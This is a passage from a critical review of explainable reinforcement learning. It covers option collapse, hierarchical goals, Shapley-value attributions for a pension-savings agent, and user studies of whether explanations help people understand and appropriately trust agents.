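The reward doesn't penalize any of this. A policy that chooses afresh at every step can be optimal, so an agent can get a high return without long options. Option-critic also makes an option more likely to stop whenever another has a higher value. An option that is slightly worse early in training therefore gets little training, and one option can come to dominate.

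Researchers have tried several remedies. The best known is a penalty for switching options, like Lek's penalty for changing the portfolio. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* rewards options for behaving differently from each other. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) gives each option its own focus of attention, and describes an earlier method that rewards options for ending in predictable states. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) has the controller choose an option's length in advance and rewards the controller for varying its choices. Running an option once for eight steps can produce the same behaviour as running it twice for four, so this reward stops the agent from always picking the shorter length.

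These remedies can keep several long options in use, but they don't ensure that a person could name what each one does. A large enough penalty for switching would make even a meaningless option last. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, it is unclear how to set the penalty for a given task, and collapse has no general solution yet.

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, September 2026) found that adding options improved option-critic's score, but that the learned stopping rule contributed nothing. Forcing every option to stop after each step left the benefit of extra options intact. The options explored so little that they often settled on the first action that looked good and never revised it. A typical option had done this in three fifths of states. Adding options didn't improve any individual option, but it cut the chance that all of them failed in the same state from 59 to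 4 percent. With exploration restored, a single option solved the task. A person who saw several options in use might assume that they had divided the work, when they were backups for one another.

Goals can also differ from where the agent actually goes. The low-level part usually earns reward for getting closer to the goal, so it can learn to move in the right direction without arriving. The high-level part learns from the result and can compensate. If the low-level part always covers half the distance to its goal, and moving 2 metres earns the most reward, the high-level part will learn to set a goal 4 metres away. The agent works well, but anyone who reads its goals will expect it to stop in the wrong place. Rietz and colleagues report a success rate for the whole task, which can't reveal such errors.

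Goals may also be vectors that the agent has learned, and people can't read a list of ten learned numbers as they can read "two metres north". A network like Kilic and colleagues', which predicts where a robot will be when a skill ends, might be one way to translate such a goal into readable terms. The translation would need testing like any other label.

### Why hierarchy helps learning

Hierarchical agents sometimes solve tasks that ordinary agents can't, but this alone doesn't show that their levels have found a meaningful way to divide the problem. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested that idea on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress. In the main hierarchical agent, the high-level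 part set a new target position every ten steps.

The researchers first trained a "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It had no goals or levels, but 30 percent of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. If choosing among meaningful goals made the task easier to learn, the shadow agent should have struggled. But as long as its training targets added up the rewards of several steps, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze.

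Nachum and colleagues then removed the hierarchical agent and copied only its way of exploring. In one version, the robot sometimes spent several steps heading for a random position. In another, it switched at random among five ordinary agents, each controlling it for several steps at a time. Each version matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They concluded that hierarchy helped mostly by improving exploration, and that learning in terms of meaningful actions made a negligible difference.

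A high score is therefore poor evidence that an agent's levels mean anything. The five switching agents had no goals and no high-level policy, yet they performed about as well on most tasks. The goals may still be meaningful, because the researchers defined them as positions that anyone can read. The hierarchical agent did no worse than the shadow agent, so a designer who wants readable goals could keep the hierarchy without losing performance on these tasks.

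These conclusions apply to four related tasks and to hierarchies that act at fixed intervals. The researchers didn't test learned goals or study whether hierarchy helps an agent reuse what it has learned on new tasks, where meaningful parts might matter more.

### Checking what a part does

The most direct check is to set a part by hand and see what changes, as SkillTree did by making its agent use a single skill. For Qin and Zhao's robot, this would mean leaving the laser data unchanged and setting the mode to 0.76 for safety, then to 0.24. If the label is right, the robot should drive more slowly or keep further from obstacles at 0.76. If its driving doesn't change, the mode only describes the surroundings.

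For an agent with goals, the equivalent check is to start several runs from the same state, give each a different goal, and record where the body ends up. This would expose the robot that covers only half the distance. Its goals would still be useful, but an accurate display would show "about 2 metres" when the high-level part sets a goal of 4. The substituted goals should be ones that the high-level part issues in similar states, because failure to reach a goal the agent has never practised is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Rietz and colleagues swapped goals in this way but compared the predicted values, not the positions the robot reached.

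Predicted values need a comparison with what actually happens. For each component c, a designer can take the action in state s, let the agent continue as usual, and add up the discounted rewards of that kind. Over n runs, the average error is

$$e_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_c^{(i)} - Q_c(s,a)$$

where G_c is the return from component c in one run. The designer should force the rejected action in the same way, since its values tend to be the least reliable. Each component needs its own check, because an error in one can cancel an error in another and leave the total correct.

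If a collision loses the delivery robot 100 points, then, ignoring discounting, its collision value of −3 for the gap means a 3 percent chance of crashing there. If 30 of 500 test runs through the gap end in a collision, the true chance is probably nearer 6 percent, and the collision value should be about −6. The gap's disadvantage on collisions then grows from 2.5 to 5.5, which is more than its progress advantage of 5. The gap is still better by half a point, but only because it also saves energy.

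## Are feature attributions easier to compute and trust for a simplified agent?

Even an accurate Q-value doesn't show which features of the state produced it. When the savings agent's preference falls below zero and the agent changes the portfolio, the reason might be the investor's wealth, the time left, last year's returns or some combination. Feature attributions, usually Shapley values, divide the credit for a decision among these inputs, and Lek argues that they become practical for his simplified agent.

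### Dividing the credit

Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is what they share. Let v(C) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set C are known. With n features in the full set F, the credit for feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

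The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature i is added to the features already known. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose the savings agent had only two inputs, wealth and time left.

| Known features | Expected preference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Wealth | 0.01 |
| Time left | 0.02 |
| Both | −0.02 |

Wealth lowers the preference by 0.02 if it is added first and by 0.04 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.03. Time left lowers the preference by 0.01 if it is added first and by 0.03 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.02. The two values sum to −0.05, which is the whole drop from the average preference to the present one. They therefore explain why the preference is lower than average, which is slightly different from explaining why it is below zero.

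Shapley proved that only this formula has four properties at once. The credits add up to the total change, features with equal effects get equal credit, a feature that never changes the output gets none, and the credits for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the credits for each output. Because of the last property, a feature's credit for the preference is its credit for the value of keeping the portfolio minus its credit for the value of changing it.

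### Filling in the missing features

A neural network can't run with inputs missing, so an attribution method has to fill in the missing values and average the results. With 17 features, there are 131,072 subsets to consider. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples these subsets and estimates all the Shapley values with one weighted regression. It fills in the unknown features from randomly chosen rows of data, regardless of the known features' values.

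That is correct only if the features are independent. For the savings agent, it could combine a wealth of $900,000 with 39 years left, even though the investor started with $100,000 just one year earlier. The network was probably never trained on such a state, so its output there means little.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead took the missing values from similar cases. For each subset, their main method works as follows:

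1. Measure the distance D from the present case to every training case, using only the known features and allowing for their correlations.
2. Give each training case a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight fades with distance.
3. Keep the cases with the largest weights, for example enough to make up 90 percent of the total.
4. Fill in the unknown features from those cases, run the model on each, and take the weighted average.

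If σ is very large, every case gets the same weight and the method becomes Kernel SHAP. The neighbour method worked best when few features were known, so the researchers also tried a combination that switches to a fitted normal distribution when more than three are known. In a simulation with ten dependent features, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 0.307 for the neighbour method with a fixed σ, and 0.199 for the combination. Even for a linear model with three features, Kernel SHAP was the least accurate method once the correlations exceeded 0.05.

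The difference can reverse an explanation. For one customer in Aas and colleagues' 28-feature loan-default model, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under the combined method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

### Counting the saving

The table shows how many attributions it takes to explain the savings agents over forty years, using 17 features and about nine portfolio changes.

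| What is explained | Attributions |
|---|---|
| All seven weights, every year | 4,760 |
| The preference, at the nine changes | 153 |
| The preference, every year | 680 |
| The preference and the seven new weights, at the nine changes | 1,224 |

The second row is the best case for simplification, with 31 times fewer numbers than the first. But an investor may also want to know why the agent did nothing during a crash, which requires attributions for years without a change. The 153 attributions also don't cover the seven new weights, which come from the neural actor. Explaining those too raises the total to about a quarter of the original.

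The number of attributions also depends on which values are treated as inputs. The regime-change controller receives the seven proposed weights along with the state. There are 17 inputs if the actor and controller are treated as one function of the state, but 24 if the proposed weights are treated as separate inputs, which gives 216 attributions for nine changes.

Simplifying the agent reduces computation less than it reduces reading. A network produces all seven weights in one run, and Aas and colleagues note that the regression's main matrix calculation can be reused for every prediction. With a fixed σ, the amount of computation therefore depends mostly on how many states need explaining. Going from forty states to nine cuts computation by a factor of about four, compared with 31 for reading.

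Lek, citing Aas and colleagues, describes the conditional method as intractable beyond 13 features. Their own loan example had 28 features, so the obstacle is probably the computation needed to consider every subset rather than a strict limit on the method.

### The portfolio change of 2009

Lek tried the attributions on market history from 1991 to 2022, with the goal scaled down to about $300,000 for the shorter period. The regime-change agent changed its portfolio once, in 2009, after its largest one-year loss. The new portfolio was somewhat safer, with a risk measure of 0.140 instead of 0.185.

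According to the conditional attributions, the previous year's heavy losses on world shares and high-yield bonds pushed the agent towards changing its portfolio. A 53 percent loss on emerging-market shares and an interest rate of zero pushed it towards keeping the portfolio. A year earlier, almost every feature had pushed it towards keeping the portfolio, and only the interest rate, then 3 percent, had pushed it towards changing.

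A crash in one kind of share favoured a change, while a crash in emerging-market shares favoured staying. Lek suggests that the agent expected prices to recover. If so, it had a reason to wait after a crash in emerging markets, where it already held more than half the fund, and a reason to buy after a crash in an asset it held little of. The attributions are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Lek could have tested it by lowering the emerging-market holding in the agent's input and checking whether the same crash then favoured a change.

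Lek also ranked the features by the average size of their attributions over the whole period. The ranking changed when he replaced Kernel SHAP with the conditional method, and the importance of time left fell the most. Time left and wealth were the most strongly correlated inputs, at 0.79 (presumably the absolute value, since wealth tends to grow as time runs out). He concludes that Kernel SHAP had probably given one of them credit that belonged to the other. The choice of method therefore matters, but this comparison can't establish which ranking is right because nobody knows the true attributions for this agent.

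The case study illustrates the method but doesn't test it. It contains a single change, whereas the agent would have made about seven in 31 years if it had behaved as it did in the simulated futures. The historical data also isn't independent of the training data, because Ortec Finance's generator was partly based on it, as Lek acknowledges. If the 31 historical years also supplied the similar cases used to fill in missing features, as seems likely, each average rests on very few neighbours. By comparison, Aas and colleagues used 2,000 training cases in their simulations.

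A proper test would use thousands of portfolio changes in futures from a different generator. For each change, the researcher would set the features given the most credit to more typical values, adjust the features that depend on them, and see whether the agent still changed its portfolio. If the attributions are informative, this should reverse the decision more often than altering features at random. Lek computed attributions over the simulated test futures, but the conditional method was too slow for that many futures, so he went back to Kernel SHAP and warned that its values might be on the wrong scale.

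### Explaining an action, a prediction or a result

A researcher must decide what v(C) should measure before computing any attributions. Earlier studies mostly applied SHAP software to an agent's policy or value function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argued that neither choice explains how a feature affects the agent's performance.

They give the example of a small grid where going north is always best. The expected return is 8 from the two squares further from the goal and 9 from the two nearer ones. In a further square, the agent's vertical position gets a credit of −0.5, because knowing it lowers the predicted return from the average of 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go north and earn 8 whether or not it knew its position, so the credit explains only the prediction, not the agent's action or the return it earns.

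To measure a feature's effect on the return, researchers hide it from the agent in the state being explained, let the agent act on what it still knows, and calculate the return. These attributions can be negative. In a taxi game, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger reduced the return, because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location would be more likely to drive to the destination first.

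Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, explain an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Its predicted return is therefore zero in every position, so every square gets zero credit for the prediction, even when the agent must block a line immediately. The outcome attributions correctly give the most credit to the opponent's two squares in that line.

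Lek's preference is a prediction, because it is the difference between two Q-values. This criticism applies less to it than to an ordinary value function, since the preference's sign directly decides what the agent does. Still, a feature's share of the credit for the preference can differ from its share for the decision. In the two-feature example, wealth accounts for 60 percent of the fall in the preference. But if the agent applied its rule to each row of that table, it would change the portfolio only when it had both features, so each would get half the credit for the decision.

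Neither calculation shows whether a feature improved the investor's chance of success. If the old and new portfolios are almost equally good, wealth may change which one the agent chooses without affecting the result. Lek could measure the effect on results by hiding wealth from the agent for one decision and simulating the possible futures that follow.

The framework also covers continuous actions, by dividing the credit for each action component's expected value among the features. Beechey and colleagues give no worked example, because they would have to estimate how often the agent visits each region of a continuous state space. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) made the calculation faster by training one network to estimate v(C) and another to output the Shapley values directly. In a code-breaking game with eight features and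 53 states, the networks' mean squared error against the exact values was below 0.01. Training took about two million updates in each of the larger versions, which had 24 to 36 features.

The accuracy on the larger games is unknown because exact values aren't available for them. A low training error for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first. The experiments used discrete states and actions, and Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a remaining difficulty. If the method can be extended to continuous states, having 17 inputs won't be much of a reason to simplify an agent, and the stronger reason will be that people can't read thousands of attributions.

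### From attributions to a readable policy

Shapley values describe one state at a time, and averaging them doesn't describe the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues proved that each feature's Shapley value for an action's probability averages exactly zero over the states the agent visits, because it measures a departure from the average. Lek's ranking avoids this cancellation by ignoring signs, so it shows which features matter but not the direction of their effect.

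SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses the attributions to build a simpler policy. It computes the Shapley values for many states, sorts them into one cluster per action, and finds border points that are equally far from two clusters. It then fits a linear regression to the states that correspond to those points. With more than two actions, a border point may lie near several clusters, and its position no longer shows which action the agent would take. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* by labeling each border state with the action the original agent would take there.

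Ms Pacman has nine actions, which form 36 pairs with one border point each. Qian and colleagues fit decision trees and regressions to these points. The inputs are 16 unnamed features that a neural network extracts from the screen. One tree begins by testing whether feature 12 is at most about 14,173. A person can follow the tree's tests to an action and still not know whether the agent was avoiding a ghost.

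Lek's controller would suit the original SILVER much better, because it has named inputs and only two choices. But it may not need Shapley values. The border between keeping and changing is wherever the preference is zero, so a researcher could fit a small tree to the sign of the preference in thousands of simulated states. Comparing this tree with SILVER's would show whether the attributions add anything.

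### Objections to attributions

Conditional attributions can give credit to a feature that the agent ignores. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that meets two road signs, one pointing right and marked 10 miles, the other pointing left and marked 2 miles. Suppose the car follows only the arrows. In these two states, the arrow's direction can always be inferred from the distance, so the conditional method gives each feature a credit of 0.25 for the right turn. Filling in the missing feature independently, as Kernel SHAP does, gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance nothing, which is correct because the car ignores distance.

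Some researchers therefore prefer the independent version. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks usually make some use of every input, so completely ignored features are rare, and that the independent version relies on the agent's output in impossible states. Both points are reasonable, but the two versions suit different questions. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if the distance sensor failed needs the independent version, or better still a direct test with the sensor switched off. The conditional version is more useful for finding which information is enough to predict the turn. Aas and colleagues measured every method against the conditional definition, so their error figures show only how closely each method approximates that version.

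A second objection is that people infer reasons from Shapley values that the values don't support. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning. Their own 2023 paper is an example, because they accidentally swapped the Shapley values for the taxi's horizontal and vertical positions and then gave a plausible explanation of the swapped values. They corrected the mistake in 2025 and said the explanation came from looking at only some of the feature combinations that go into a Shapley value.

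The researchers treat each interpretation as a hypothesis and test it. In Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative credit for the agent's return. One possible reason was that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. The researchers computed the attributions for opening each square and found that it did.

Grouping features can make the attributions easier to read. Aas and colleagues add up the credits of correlated features, and Beechey and colleagues suggest a variant that treats each group as a single player, which also reduces the computation. The savings agent's inputs fall naturally into five groups, namely returns, current weights, inflation, wealth and time left. Treating each group as a player would leave 32 subsets instead of 131,072, and 45 attributions for nine changes. But it would have hidden the most puzzling part of the 2009 decision,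 which is that losses on world shares and losses on emerging-market shares pushed the agent in opposite directions.

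## Do people understand these agents better?

An explanation can describe an agent accurately and still not help anyone, so researchers have to test it on people, but they seldom do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, of which only 16 included a user study. Very few user studies involve continuous actions.

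### What a study can measure

"Understanding" covers several abilities, and a person may have one without the others. The table applies them to Lek's savings agent.

| Measure | Question for a member of the pension board |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Will the agent change the portfolio this year? |
| Spotting faults | Does it react badly to some kinds of crash? |
| Choosing the better agent | Which of two versions reaches the goal more often? |
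| Relying on it appropriately | Should the board follow this recommendation? |
| Feeling informed | Was the explanation clear and satisfying? |

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on the last measure, which records opinions, and should test what people can do with an explanation. Asking people to predict the agent's next action is an easy test to set up for a game, but it suits continuous control badly because hardly anyone could name seven portfolio weights or 17 torques. Gyevnar and Towers therefore suggest offering a few possible actions to choose from, though the score depends on how different the wrong options are from the right one.

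Agents that rarely act have the opposite problem, because people can easily guess what they will do. Lek's regime-change agent keeps its portfolio in 77 percent of years, so someone who knows nothing about it can score 77 percent by always answering "keep". A fairer test would use equal numbers of years with and without a change.

Gyevnar and Towers also propose testing people by asking for the agent's next sub-goal, but they know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. A hierarchical controller partly solves this, because the sub-goal its high-level part has currently chosen is recorded. The recorded sub-goal can still be misleading. If a robot always covers only half the distance to its sub-goal, a person who correctly predicts where it will stop would be marked wrong.

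*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) combines two of the other measures. Participants chose the better of two versions of an agent, and the researchers scored each choice on the one game board the participant had worked with and on a fixed set of 18 boards. The larger set matters because the version that does better on one board may not be better overall. At the end, participants decided whether to let the agent play or to play themselves.

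### Working out a tree's output by hand

The most direct evidence on continuous actions comes from Paleja and colleagues, who tested their decision trees for driving, in which each leaf holds a small linear rule. They showed 34 people a tree, a tree written out as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. For each model, participants used three sets of inputs to calculate two outputs, acceleration and lane change, for a score out of six.

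People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 for each). Paleja and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in charts. The tree and the paragraph did about equally well, so the diagram doesn't seem to matter much. A picture of the traffic didn't help significantly either.

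The study shows that people can run such a controller by hand for one step, which is a narrow kind of understanding. In a similar tree for the lunar lander, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. At an angle of 0.1, a person can calculate the outputs as 0.41 and 0.48 but may still not know whether the lander is about to tip over. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that an output such as a steering angle may mean little to end users. Their participants didn't improve with practice. They did best on the first set of inputs, perhaps because they grew tired or because the later sets described busier traffic.

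Qian and colleagues gave people a similar exercise with their simple policies for Atari games. They also showed people pairs of clips, one from the original agent and one from its simple copy, and asked them how much they trusted each agent's decisions. These ratings may mostly reflect how well each agent plays.

### Showing people what the agent expects

Splitting an agent's predicted return by kind of reward has better support from user studies, although only for discrete actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people without training in AI to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent attacked one of four areas. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. Along with the action, one group saw bars for each kind of expected reward, another saw saliency maps (which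 highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates), a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

At the end, all participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The effect sizes below are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | p |
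|---|---|---|
| Bars and maps vs neither | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| Bars vs no bars | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| Maps vs no maps | 0.31 | 0.086 |

The bars also helped some people find a fault. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned its values while still exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, and its predictions still included those accidents after exploration had stopped. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 0.3 percent, but the researchers picked out this fault after reading the answers. About 54 other people saw the bars and didn't mention the fault.

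Better descriptions didn't consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. Some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people in the control group used simple rules, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", that happened to be right. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did worse than chance.

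*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combined reward bars with policy summaries, which show an agent's behaviour in a few selected states. These were either the states where the agent's choice mattered most or a random sample, and they appeared with or without the bars. The study had 127 people judge highway-driving agents and 159 judge Pacman agents. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent favoured, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, or whether it favoured neither.

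The bars improved accuracy in both settings (p < 0.02 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pacman). Choosing important states helped only in Pacman. The size of the effect is easiest to see for a driving agent that valued speed only slightly more than changing lanes:

| States shown | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% correct | 44% correct |
| Important | 26% correct | 55% correct |

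Guessing among three possible answers would be right 33 percent of the time, so videos alone may have misled people about this agent. The researchers acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well, because the bars nearly display the answer. The same people might have done no better at predicting a lane change.

### Announcing the current subtask

A hierarchical controller can report its own high-level choices. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tests whether receiving these reports helps people. In the study, 38 people cooked with an agent in the video game Overcooked. The agent's high-level part picks one of 12 subtasks, such as fetching an onion or serving soup. Participants received these choices as text, as speech or not at all.

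Over four sessions, the explanations had no significant effect on performance, though people who received them tended to improve faster. With about 13 people per group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It also didn't measure whether people could predict what the agent would do, so the explanations may have helped people understand the agent without helping them cook faster.

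An announcement such as "getting an onion" also told people only the agent's current choice, because the high-level part chooses again at every step and could choose differently at the next one. In a pilot with eight students, announcing the choice at every step made the explanations hard to follow, so the researchers switched to announcing it only at moments that mattered for coordination. This is some evidence for Lek's view that people need fewer decisions to follow, although the researchers reduced only the number of announcements and the agent still made a decision at every step.

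Overcooked has discrete actions, and no study seems to have tested directly whether hierarchical, skill-level or sparse-decision explanations help people understand an agent with continuous actions. The closest may be Cheng and colleagues' experiment with penalty-shootout videos, which tested only whether the highlighted moments matched people's intuition. There is therefore still no evidence on whether SkillTree, SMoSE and Lek's savings agent are easier for people to understand, which is the question that motivated them.

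### Measuring simplicity without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often use counts instead, such as the number of nodes in a tree, arithmetic operations per action or decisions per episode. An agent can look simple by one count and complex by another. SkillTree's selector needs at most six comparisons per choice, but the whole tree contains 63 tests. Lek's controller rarely changes the portfolio, but it uses a neural network to make each change.

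Kohler and colleagues measured the first two kinds of effort separately. They used the time a computer takes to produce one action to estimate the work of calculating it by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the work of reading all of it. Because a program's speed also depends on factors unrelated to its complexity, they rewrote every policy as a plain list of sums and comparisons and ran them all on the same type of processor. For example, a linear rule for Mountain Car becomes three formulas with two inputs each, followed by a search for the largest result.

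Decision trees were faster than neural networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues say their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. But no one in their experiment read a policy, and the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers. The agreement is also rather loose, because almost any ranking would have had some support. The user studies supported results that favored trees, while results that favored networks fit the argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

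Paleja and colleagues' experiment gives more direct support, since people were faster and more accurate with trees. But it compared different kinds of model, so it doesn't show that a tree with 8 leaves is easier to understand than one with 16. They say the relationship between a tree's size and its interpretability is unclear.

Kohler and colleagues tried to use the features of a task to predict how long a policy would take to run. The number of inputs accounted for 81 percent of the predictive importance, and the number of actions or action components for about 1 percent. On this measure, hiding inputs would simplify an agent far more than restricting its actions. But their tasks had between 2 and 452 inputs and at most six continuous action components, so the comparison is uneven and may not apply to a body with 700 actuators.

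### Steering a trained agent

Another practical test of understanding is whether a person can deliberately make the agent do something. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) found a way to steer trained agents without retraining them or restricting their actions beforehand.

They run the agent for a few episodes and record the output of every unit in its network, along with physical quantities such as speed and turning rate. They break each recording into short overlapping windows and calculate how strongly it varies at each frequency. For each physical quantity, they pick the unit with the most similar frequency pattern. If a robot's turning rate rises and falls twice a second, for example, they look for a unit whose output does the same, even if the two are out of step.

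The timing difference shows which way to push the unit. If p is the average phase difference, between −π and π, the output to impose on the unit is

$$v = c\,\rho, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{2|p|}{\pi}$$

When the unit's output and the quantity rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1, so a high output should increase the quantity. When they are exactly opposed, ρ is −1 and the sign reverses. The researchers usually find the strength c by trial and error. A key press then holds the unit at v for a while, and activating several units together can produce a more complicated movement. A two-legged robot that had learned only to move forward did a backflip when the researchers activated the units for height, pitch and knee force.

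The method was tested on a driving agent trained with PPO in light traffic. The test roads had about three times as many cars, plus cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people with driving licences helped the agent, either by pressing keys that triggered behaviours or by taking over the steering and acceleration. Each collision added 1 to the cost.

| Driver | Success | Cost per episode | Steps of human input |
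|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| Agent and person with behaviour keys | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Agent and person who takes the wheel | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

The pair had almost no collisions with fewer than three key presses' worth of input. In another test, a four-legged robot that couldn't sense obstacles got 2.6 times as far through a forest of them when a person steered it, nearly matching a robot trained there with vision.

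These results show that the units affect the behaviour they are named after, which nobody has shown for the roles that Vincze and colleagues read from SMoSE's weights. The results don't show that people understood the agent's own decisions. The drivers could see the cones and knew how to avoid them, and they succeeded just as often without the agent. Someone can know that a key makes the car move left without knowing when or why the agent moves left by itself. The backflip is the clearest example, because the robot never did one until someone forced its units to unusual values.

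Policy Dissection still challenges Lek's approach, because people who mainly want to correct an agent at the right moment may not need a simplified agent. But a pension board that wants to know whether the agent's recommendation is sound gets little from a control that changes the recommendation.

### Does a tidy account only raise trust?

Critics of high-level explanations worry that a short, fluent account makes people trust an agent more without helping them understand it. For example, "opening the microwave" sounds like a plan, even if the actions the underlying network chooses will miss the handle.

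The closest support comes from an earlier Minecraft study, also led by Paleja, in which people worked with an agent that had a hand-written hierarchical policy. According to Fernandes and Sardinha's summary, novices did better when the agent reported what it was doing but not when they saw its full decision tree, and experts did worse with explanations. People rated the explainable agent more highly whether or not it helped them.

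People may also simply like feedback. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people shared control of a robot using various interfaces, and in each task only three of them preferred an interface without feedback. This preference is a good reason to provide feedback, but it doesn't show that the feedback helped anyone understand the robot.

Towers and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can't judge their own understanding. They trained Ms Pacman agents, each with one of four goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving or losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw game situations with four kinds of explanation and had to identify the agent's goal. Random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time.

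| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although they were right about half as often. For the three explanations other than the video, they were confident or very confident in 588 of 1,200 answers. They got 29 percent of those right, the same percentage as for all 1,200. The reward forecast, which came from the time-splitting method described earlier, did much better than chance only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Its expected rewards were negative, so people only had to look at the sign.

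However, every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show that explanations made people overconfident. Participants might have been just as confident after watching the game without explanations. None of the explanations described a hierarchical controller.

Other results go against the objection. In the highway and Pacman experiments, reward bars made people more accurate than videos did but no more confident or satisfied, so understanding rose without trust. In Overcooked, spoken explanations significantly weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent, while text did not. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest the voice led people to expect a real partner, which the agent couldn't be. Paleja and colleagues' driving trees raised both accuracy and ratings. A tidy explanation can therefore raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, and ratings are a poor guide to whether people understand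 the agent.

The objection is about reliance, and testing it requires cases where the agent is wrong. Suppose board members see recommendations from the savings agent, half of them good and half bad, and accept 60 percent of each kind. If adding the preference raises acceptance to 80 percent for both kinds, the preference has only made the agent more persuasive. If acceptance rises to 80 percent for good recommendations and falls to 40 percent for bad ones, the board has become better at judging when to trust the agent. Lek's simulated markets could supply both kinds of recommendations for such a test.
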